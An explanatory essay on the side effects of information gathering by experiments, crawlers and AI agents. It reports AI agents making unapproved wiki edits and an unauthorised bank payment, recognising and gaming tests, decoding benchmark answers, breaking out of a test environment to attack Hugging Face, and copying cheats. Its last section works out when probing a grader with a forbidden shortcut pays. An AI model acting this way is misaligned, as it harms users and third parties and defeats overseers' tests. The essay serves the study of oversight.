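The largest change in the share of emotional words was only 0.02 standard deviations. Participants wrote an average of about 200 words each. At that rate, someone who saw fewer positive posts would use one fewer positive word about every five weeks. But a small average effect can hide a large effect on a few people, such as users who were already depressed, and word counts measure feelings only indirectly.

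The public reaction was mostly about consent. Kramer and colleagues counted users' acceptance of Facebook's general data policy as informed consent. A month after publication, Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, responded in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (2014). Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the US rules for research on people. Cornell University, where two of the researchers worked, had decided that its review programme did not cover the experiment because Facebook ran it for internal purposes. Verma defended the decision to publish, but was concerned that Facebook might not have fully respected the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

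Facebook was probing, since it hid the posts to learn what would happen, but people designed the experiment and the software only carried it out. *Companies Are Running Experiments on Millions of Users Every Year* (Thomke, 2020) reports that companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft each run more than ten thousand such experiments a year, and that a single one can involve millions of users.

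### Systems that choose their own experiments

Some systems also decide which experiment to run next. Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring or Exploiting?*, call this autonomous experimentation. They argue that its particular risks have received too little attention, although companies are already trying it on a massive scale. They are most concerned about services that large populations depend on, such as transport and healthcare.

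Suppose a navigation app knows that the usual road takes 20 minutes and that a new road takes either 15 or 30 minutes, with equal odds. The first driver to try the new road loses 2.5 minutes on average. If it is faster, the next 100 drivers save five minutes each, so the test saves them 250 minutes on average. An app that minimises total driving time will therefore send a driver down the new road to test it.

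Bird and colleagues judge experiments like this by three principles from research ethics:

- **Respect for persons** means protecting users' autonomy. The driver asked for the best route and did not volunteer for a test.
- **Beneficence** means keeping the risk to users low. Ten extra minutes matter much more to someone on the way to hospital, but the app counts every driver's minutes equally.
- **Justice** means sharing the risk fairly. The app has most to learn where it has least data, so people in rarely travelled areas may do more than their share of the testing.

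The app's objective at least includes the driver's lost time. It leaves out the extra traffic for people who live on the new road.

An autonomous system can also expose fewer people to a bad option than a fixed trial does. A trial that splits drivers equally between the two roads sends half of them down the slower one until the trial ends, while an adaptive system can stop sending them there as soon as the evidence is clear.

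But adaptation makes a system harder to assess before release. The app's designers could check in advance that it never runs tests on the road to a hospital, but not which drivers it will choose for its tests, since that depends on what it learns from earlier drivers. An essay on feedback between people and algorithms, published by the US Social Science Research Council (SSRC), argues that nobody can test adaptive algorithms for bias, but the hospital example shows that this is too strong as a general rule.

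### Crawlers and server load

A crawler is a program that downloads web pages automatically, often to provide training data for AI models. It typically follows links and saves whatever it finds, without estimating which page would reduce its uncertainty most. The burden this places on websites is a side effect of collecting the data.

The bandwidth used to download images and other media from the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, grew by 50% between January 2024 and April 2025, according to a staff post quoted in Pixel Envy's *How Crawlers Impact the Operations of the Wikimedia Projects*. The staff attributed the growth largely to programs collecting images for AI models.

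In slides presented in July 2025, Wikimedia Foundation staff explained why automated requests cost more to serve than human ones. People tend to read the same popular pages, so Wikimedia keeps copies of these on servers close to readers. Crawlers also request pages that hardly anyone reads, and these requests more often have to go to the main data centre. Bots made 35% of page views but 65% of the most expensive traffic. If both figures cover the same kinds of request, a bot's page view is about 3.4 times as likely as a person's to be expensive.

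The extra load also leaves less spare capacity for sudden surges in traffic, according to the staff's warning reprinted in The Signpost (2025), a newspaper for Wikipedia's editors. When the Catholic Church announced the election of Pope Leo XIV in May 2025, for example, readers rushed to an article that editors were constantly updating, so the stored copies kept going out of date.

These figures may be too low, because some crawlers imitate human readers. In May and June 2025, large numbers of bots did this to get past Wikipedia's detection systems, as Heise reported in *Wikipedia: Bot traffic increasingly disguises itself as human*. Montti (2026), in *AI Bots Keep Overloading Servers. Should Website Owners Keep Paying?*, describes a 300% surge in bot traffic to other websites that brought their owners no new revenue.

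A crawler can often get its information without the side effect, unlike the controller in the motor example, which could not get the information without the jolt. Wikimedia, for example, sells AI companies access to its data in a form made for heavy use, so they can get much of the same content without overloading the public servers.

### OpenAI's agents on Wikimedia's sites

An AI agent looking for an answer comes closer to probing than a crawler does, because it can choose each request based on what it has already found. In October 2026, Wikimedia announced that it had found activity by agents it believed OpenAI was operating. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) describes unapproved edits, failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool, and heavy automated traffic. Wikimedia found no evidence that the agents had compromised its systems or data.

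Most of the edits were tests on practice pages that ordinary readers don't see. An agent that makes a test edit to find out whether it can edit the site is probing it. A few edits changed a citation tool's settings. Wikimedia thought these changes could have turned the tool into a relay for fetching data from other websites, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian report *Wikimedia Accuses OpenAI's AI Agents of Millions of Requests to Its Platforms* (2026). The agents also tried to use the note-taking tool as a relay but failed.

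The heavy traffic probably did more harm. The agents sent millions of requests, crawled millions of pages and ran hundreds of thousands of searches on the Wikidata Query Service, which lets anyone search Wikimedia's database of facts. Wikimedia said this traffic may have contributed to a partial outage in May 2026. Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026), citing Wikimedia's incident record, reports that during the outage half of outside queries timed out and six servers supplied data more than 20 hours old.

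The engineers' own account, in a ticket on Wikimedia Phabricator (the foundation's public task tracker), supports part of this explanation. The ticket appears to be about the same outage. Timeouts returned to normal once staff filtered out traffic that matched certain scrapers. This is good evidence that automated traffic caused the timeouts, but it doesn't show how much of that traffic came from OpenAI.

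Selena Deckelmann, Wikimedia's chief product and technology officer, called on AI companies to make their agents easy for website owners to identify. TechSpot's *Wikipedia says rogue AI agents from OpenAI edited its private wikis* (2026) quotes her as saying that owners should be able to choose how these agents interact with their services. Wikimedia already allows bots to edit if their operators disclose them and the community approves. An identifiable agent could still overload a server, but staff could slow it down or contact its operator without first finding out who was responsible.

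### What an agent's queries reveal

An agent can harm its own user even when its requests put no strain on a website, because each request reveals something to the recipient about what the user wants to know. Fortune (2026) reports a case from Vanderbilt University, which has a public page of visitor statistics. Agents requested the address of one campus news item tens of thousands of times, and in doing so wrote their searches for FBI crime data and one user's access key into a public log. Anyone who found the key might have been able to use it in that user's place.

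Queries that look harmless individually can also identify someone when combined. Suppose an agent looks up the side effects of a drug, clinics in a particular town and the sick-pay rules for teachers. In a country of 50 million adults, one in 1,000 takes the drug, one in 500 lives in the town and one in 50 is a teacher. If these facts are independent, 50,000 people take the drug, 100 of them live in the town, and two of those are teachers. An observer who sees all three queries and assumes that they concern the user can narrow the user's identity to those two people.

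The agent could hide the user's question by downloading information about every drug and every town, then searching it privately. But this would put the same kind of load on websites as a crawler does. Reducing one side effect of gathering information can therefore increase another.

### Feedback loops in language-model agents

Repeated rounds of acting and observing can also lead to harm, even if each observation is harmless. In the Berkeley doctoral dissertation *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*, Pan (2026) studied this in language models that received no further training. Only the model's input text, which included the results of its earlier actions, changed between rounds.

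Let R(w) be how well state w of the world scores on the stated objective, and S(w) the amount of harm that the objective leaves out. Pan says that in-context reward hacking has occurred between a starting state w₀ and a final state wₙ if

R(w₀) < R(wₙ) and S(w₀) < S(wₙ).

This condition compares only the start and the end, so it does not show that pursuing the objective caused the harm. We have to look at the experiments for that.

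In one experiment, GPT-4 wrote Twitter (now X) posts about 100 news stories in the style of four news organisations. In each round it had to write a more engaging post than the previous one. GPT-3.5 judged which of the two was more engaging, and the winner became the starting point for the next round. After about ten rounds the posts were more engaging, but a standard classifier also rated them as more toxic. Over the rounds, a post about a deadly crowd crush in Seoul changed from a call for prayers to one that blamed the country's leaders and warned readers that their city could be next.

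This was closer to passive learning than to probing, because the experiment compared posts automatically and GPT-4 never had to decide whether a comparison was worth making. GPT-4 was also instructed to produce something more engaging every time, which may account for part of the increase.

When Pan told GPT-4 to avoid toxic posts, toxicity still rose, though by less. Using a larger model did not solve the problem either, since larger models in the Claude 3 family produced more engaging and more toxic posts than smaller ones. Preventing an agent from seeing its own earlier posts would not be enough, because toxicity also rose when four agents competed and each started from the most engaging post any of them had written.

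Another set of experiments used ToolEmu's 144 simulated tasks. Pan made some of the tool calls fail. In one run, an agent had to send $332 to someone called John:

1. It tried to pay from the user's savings account, but the balance was too low.
2. It tried to add $1,000 to the account, but the bank details were invalid.
3. It listed the user's linked accounts and found a checking account.
4. It paid John from the checking account without asking the user.

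The agent listed the accounts deliberately to gather information. This changed nothing in the bank, but it gave the agent what it needed to make an unauthorised payment. The agent also skipped the most important check, which was to ask the user whether it could take the money from somewhere else.

In runs with three errors, the agents' violations tended to become more severe after each error. This could partly be because later steps are riskier anyway. Pan's test of different error rates is better evidence because it changed the number of errors directly. GPT-3.5 committed more violations when each tool call had a 70% chance of failing than when the chance was 10%. But errors may also make runs longer, which gives an agent more chances to break a rule.

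Pan's evidence that errors make agents more helpful is weaker. The helpfulness score adds up results from tasks with no errors, then those with one error, and so on. This total cannot fall, so its rise shows only that agents completed some tasks after errors.

Pan also describes failures in deployed products. Google's Bard assistant looked up the departure airport for a business trip and got it wrong, then invented train times from that airport without checking the airport first. In another case, a user extracted the hidden instructions of Microsoft's Sydney chatbot and posted them on Twitter. In a later conversation with the same user, the chatbot became hostile after an ordinary search returned the post, which was a consequence of its own earlier behaviour.

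The experiments used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude models up to Claude 3, which are now several generations old. Pan also warns that the simulated settings are simpler than the real world. The experiments show that feedback can increase harm without training, but not how large the effect would be in a current product.

### How often harm occurs, and why agents act

The number of incidents doesn't give a rate of harm unless we also know how many times harm could have occurred. If a website's owner finds ten harmful visits by agents, the rate is one in 1,000 for 10,000 total agent visits, but one in a million for ten million. Companies that operate agents may know the total, but website owners usually don't, especially when the agents look like human visitors.

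Even the count of incidents may be wrong, because one incident can have several database entries. The OECD, an international organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents in which at least three entries cover the takeover of one German programming wiki by OpenAI's agents. Counting entries would therefore count this takeover at least three times. The entries also differ in their details. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates the start to May 2023, while OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) gives spring 2024. Both report more than 15,000 edits. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) reports more than 18,000 messages and adds an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

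Incidents also become public only if someone looks for them and reports them. Wikimedia began investigating after other organisations described agents on their sites, and it focused on OpenAI's agents. Its findings therefore cannot show whether OpenAI's agents cause more trouble than those of other companies. According to NDTV, OpenAI had treated the German case as an AI misalignment problem that did not need urgent disclosure. The company later said it was "past time" to set clear standards for disclosing such incidents.

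An agent's reasons are even harder to establish. A server log shows what an agent requested and when, but the same request could be part of a search for an answer, a test of what the site allows, or bulk copying. The notes agents left on Wikimedia's servers concerned their own tasks, and Wikimedia found no evidence that other agents had used the notes to coordinate, but TechSpot describes agents as apparently trying to coordinate through Wikimedia's pages. To decide between such explanations, investigators would need the agent's instructions and a record of everything it had seen before it acted. They would also have to rerun the agent with one of these changed, which a website owner cannot do.

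## Tests of AI agents: learning about the evaluator

A developer tests an AI agent before release to find out how it behaves, so the test is a probe. The agent may react to the test, as the operator did on hearing the motor overload, and its reaction can make the results unreliable. An agent that behaves well only when it thinks someone is testing it will pass and may still do harm after release.

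An agent may recognise a test from its appearance, for example if every email in a fictional inbox points to the same temptation. It may also reason about who will grade its work and what they will reward. Or it may look for more evidence, for instance by searching for the grading program. Only the last of these is an information-gathering action, because recognition and reasoning use evidence the agent already has.

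Recognising a test is called evaluation awareness. METR (2026), a nonprofit that assesses AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 and recommended investigating evaluation awareness more deeply.

### Recognising a test

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measured separately how well Opus 4.6 could recognise tests and how often it mentioned them. It spent three working days with an early version of the model, in simulations of work inside an AI company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 includes the results:

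| Measure | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned a test, share of interactions | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Picked out the test from a pair of conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognised a single conversation as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Guessing would give 50% in the second row. If Opus 4.6 guessed whenever it could not tell, its 80% means it could tell in 60% of pairs. It was better than the older models at recognising tests, but mentioned them much less often. A model's failure to mention a test is therefore poor evidence that it hasn't noticed one. However, the institute asked the recognition questions directly, so the answers don't show whether the model had tests in mind while it worked.

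Anthropic tested whether this awareness affects behaviour. Its researchers compared Opus 4.6's internal activity on pairs of prompts, such as one describing a test and one describing an ordinary conversation. They then suppressed the difference while another model audited Opus 4.6's behaviour. Suppressing one of these differences moderately increased misbehaviour, while suppressing the others, or random patterns, had much smaller effects. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 may cooperate with misuse somewhat more in real use than in tests. It also offered a more reassuring explanation: reasoning about whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same with real users.

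Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found no severe misbehaviour in Opus 4.6. But Apollo gave no formal assessment, because the model mentioned tests so often in the scenarios that Apollo thought the results were little evidence either way.

Passing a test is weaker evidence that a model is safe if the model can recognise tests. Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that an unsafe model misbehaves in half of the tests it doesn't recognise and never in those it does. If it recognises no tests, five clean results reduce the probability that it is unsafe from 50% to 3%. If it recognises 80% of tests, the same results reduce that probability only to 37%.

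Apollo had a similar problem with a later model, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Astra mentioned tests in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. In one scenario, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo did not consider such low rates substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because of the model's awareness of being tested and the short testing period.

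OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its staff's past coding tasks with simulated tools. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these replays and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original conversations, which came from several models. Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. It received about 57% fewer when OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned a test, so stated awareness does not explain Astra's better record. Unstated awareness might still explain it, because OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning generally reveals less about its misbehaviour than Sol's does.

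The testers used different scenarios and definitions, so their percentages do not form a trend. Comparable figures may also become harder to get. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release.

### Reasoning about the grader

In March 2026, OpenAI published *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a study of how models reason about grading. In tabletop games, metagaming means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. The researchers use the word for reasoning about feedback or oversight that is not part of the scenario the model was given.

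Metagaming is broader than evaluation awareness. A model can metagame without deciding whether it is in a test, and it can be wrong about the grader's criteria. In one example, a model had instructions not to use code for its calculations. It considered using code anyway, but obeyed because it reasoned that someone might see the code. That reason would no longer apply if the model thought nobody was watching.

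The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a phase of reinforcement learning that aimed to make it more capable, before any safety training. They used alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The share of responses in which o3 wrote that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% over this phase, although the training included no such tests. The share stayed at zero on capability tests, so o3 was not mentioning alignment tests in every kind of test. Metagaming in the broader sense increased on both kinds.

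Longer reasoning does not explain the increase. In one scenario, metagaming became steadily more common while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same. o3 also did not become much better at telling real conversations from tests when asked. Training seems to have changed how often the model brought up testing more than how well it could recognize a test.

One comparison gave o3 two versions of a question-answering test. Both stated that o3 was being evaluated and that its score could block its deployment. In the first version, a score above a certain threshold would block deployment, while in the second, a score below it would. Signs of evaluation awareness increased over training only in the first version, which was the only one that gave the model a reason to underperform. The mentions of an evaluation and a threat to deployment cannot alone explain this difference, since they appeared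 in both versions.

More reasoning about oversight did not necessarily change what o3 did. In another scenario, the model answered a private survey and then had to give a safety board a copy of its answers. As training went on, it considered more ways someone might check the copy. Its rate of misaligned actions fluctuated but ended close to where it started.

The training between the end of the capability phase and release included safety training and had uneven effects. In an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In the test that gave the model a reason to underperform, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions from 1.7% to 10.8%. In a test about falsifying records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. For that last test, OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons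 or not to write down its reasoning about oversight.

Metagaming was rare in ordinary use. Researchers confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's internal coding conversations and about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's responses. The model did not show awareness that it was in real use in any of the confirmed cases. Still, a rate of 0.03% would mean about 300 cases per million responses.

The card for GPT-6 Astra adds a narrower category, "oversight gaming", for cases where a model acts on such reasoning in a way that undermines what the test was meant to measure. Another model judges this from the written reasoning, so the judgement does not establish what caused the behaviour, as OpenAI acknowledges.

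### Acting to find out

As o3 reasoned more about reward during training, it also began to search its surroundings for a grader it assumed was there. Such a search is a probe, but it is usually harmless if the model only reads files.

Claude Opus 4.6 went further on two questions in BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. It worked out that it was being tested, identified the benchmark, and decoded the protected answers, according to Anthropic's findings, which The Decoder describes in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*.

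In one case, the model started with an ordinary search across dozens of websites and twelve languages. After hundreds of failed searches, it began to suspect that the oddly specific question came from a benchmark. It compared the question with 122 questions from another benchmark, ruled that benchmark out, and checked others until it found BrowseComp. This was probing in the strict sense, because each result determined what the model investigated next. The model confirmed the decoded answer with a normal search in one of the two cases and submitted it directly in the other.

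Opus 4.6 tried the same strategy on 16 more questions but failed for technical reasons. Including these attempts, it investigated the test on about 1.4% of the questions. In four cases the investigation completely replaced the original search, and the model never gave a usable answer.

The Decoder also reports a rate of 0.87% when several agents worked together and 0.24% for a single agent. These match the 11 and 3 "unintended solutions" that Anthropic counted in its system card, so they appear to include more than the two decoded answers. When Anthropic blocked the leaked answers and reran the 11 questions, the agents still solved eight, and the overall score fell only slightly, from 86.81% to 86.57%.

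Anthropic does not regard the episode as an alignment failure, because nobody had restricted how the model could search. The model's task was to find the right answer. Its objective did not include the testers' interest in a valid measurement, so spoiling that measurement was a side effect.

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents took part over seven days. The agents found a general way to cheat on a set of hacking exercises within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept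 the results. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. If so, the agents harmed an outside company to learn about their evaluator, and that harm did not affect their score.

An agent can also ask its overseer what it may do, which is usually a much safer probe if the agent waits for an answer and follows it. The UK AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra often asked the user for permission before acting (81%), but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%), in some cases after noting that they were automated.

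Astra attacked targets outside the exercise far less often when its instructions were clearer. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet access more explicitly. All the targets were simulated, and Astra often considered that possibility. The institute does not yet know how much this affected Astra's actions. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that a target is fake, the results are weaker evidence about real use. In earlier security incidents, however, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before going beyond their instructions. An agent that mistakes real use for a test may do more harm than one that never thinks about tests.

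### Learning from accepted cheats

An agent can learn about its evaluator without investigating anything. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems that included one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade cheating to pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

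In one experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In other experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The agents did not have to test the checker themselves, because they could learn passively from the result of a teammate's probe, as could any other agent that saw it.

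One sentence in the instructions could have a similar effect. When Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, though they hadn't seen anyone else's work. When a team's instructions lacked that sentence and the record was empty, 4 of 68 cheated.

Learning what the checker accepts cannot explain all the copying, because some agents also cheated after seeing rejected cheats. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw these cheats in the record (34%) went on to cheat. Vaid suggests that the record also shows agents how to cheat, since it contains working code that passes a test no honest solution can pass. The recorded verdict still matters, because a single line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

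The effect partly carried over to new work. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so most of the effect depended on the original conversation. In a separate experiment with networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

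Susceptibility also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating by other models. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning reduced this to 12, and a second reduced it to 2. But when a cheat in the record was labelled as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

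The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar case among agents proving theorems. One agent found a flaw in the grader while trying to get a proof accepted. The platform automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones.

Outside experiments, it is harder to tell whether exposure causes cheating. The agents in the Hugging Face incident shared their discoveries on a message board. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that an agent would probably not have found the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid avoids this problem by choosing what each agent sees.

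### When probing an overseer pays

In the two-step example, probing was worthwhile only if the controller had a later action to improve, could learn something that would still be true then, and did not give up too much to learn it. The same conditions apply to an agent that is unsure how strict its overseer is.

Suppose an agent will do N similar tasks for the same grader. Honest work scores 1 on each. A forbidden shortcut scores 2 if the grader is lax and −4 if it is strict, and the agent considers both equally likely. On a single task, the shortcut has an average score of −1, so an agent that cares only about its score does honest work. If there are more tasks, it can try the shortcut once and then do whatever scores best. Its expected total is

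½ × 2N + ½ × (−4 + N − 1) = 1.5N − 2.5,

compared with N for honest work throughout. Testing the grader therefore pays if there are more than five tasks. The table changes one feature at a time.

| Version of the example | Tasks needed before testing the grader pays |
|---|---|
| Original | 6 |
| Strict grader scores the shortcut 0 instead of −4 | 2 |
| Agent is 90% sure that the grader is strict | 46 |
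| A new grader, lax or strict at random, for each task | Never |
| Agent would do honest work whatever it learned | Never |

An overseer controls several of these features. It can penalize the agent more for failed tests, make strict checks more likely, or change graders so that lessons from one task do not carry over to the next. It can also train agents that have no use for the answer. Claude Opus 5.5 appeared to be such an agent in Vaid's experiments.

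Several of the findings fit this account. Signs of evaluation awareness in o3 increased only when the model had a reason to underperform, which is when knowing more about the test could change its behaviour. Opus 4.6 investigated BrowseComp after ordinary searching had failed, when trying something else risked less. Anthropic also found that the model sometimes suspected a test when it was stuck, for example when it had to use an empty database or prove a false theorem. The agents in the Hugging Face incident had days to use what they learned and could share it with one another, so one discovery could be useful many times. Vaid's agents can learn the result of a probe without running one if they see a cheat accepted. In the example, an agent that sees the grader accept a shortcut can expect 2 from using the shortcut instead of −1, even if it has only one task left.

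Other findings fit less well. Information has value only if it might change a decision, but o3 reasoned more and more about oversight in the survey scenario without behaving very differently. In the four BrowseComp attempts that ended without a usable answer, the agent also seems to have misjudged the drawbacks of gathering more information. It resembled the cart with an exploration bonus, which kept leaving its post to gather information it no longer needed.

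A rival explanation is that models think about the grader out of habit, without weighing whether it is useful. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever tends to come before a high score, so if thinking about the grader often helped during training, a model may keep doing it afterwards. OpenAI considers this plausible and suggests that metagaming may be so broadly useful for earning reward that intensive training tends to select for it. Habit would explain why o3 brought up tests more often without getting much better at recognising them, and why models occasionally reason about graders in ordinary conversations. It could also explain the results of the comparison of incentives, because training can produce a habit that appears only in certain situations.

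Experimenters could separate the two explanations by changing only how many tasks remain. An agent that weighs the value of information should stop testing its grader on the last task, while one acting from habit may keep testing.

How overseers should respond depends on whether the agent is weighing pros and cons or acting out of habit. Unpredictable checks would discourage an agent that weighs pros and cons, but might do little about a habit. Training against the habit may teach a model to hide its reasoning about oversight instead of giving it up. Overseers can also strengthen the habit by accident. When developers turn misbehaviour caught in real use into new tests, and then improve the model's scores on those tests, they may be selecting for models that misbehave only where they are unlikely to be caught.
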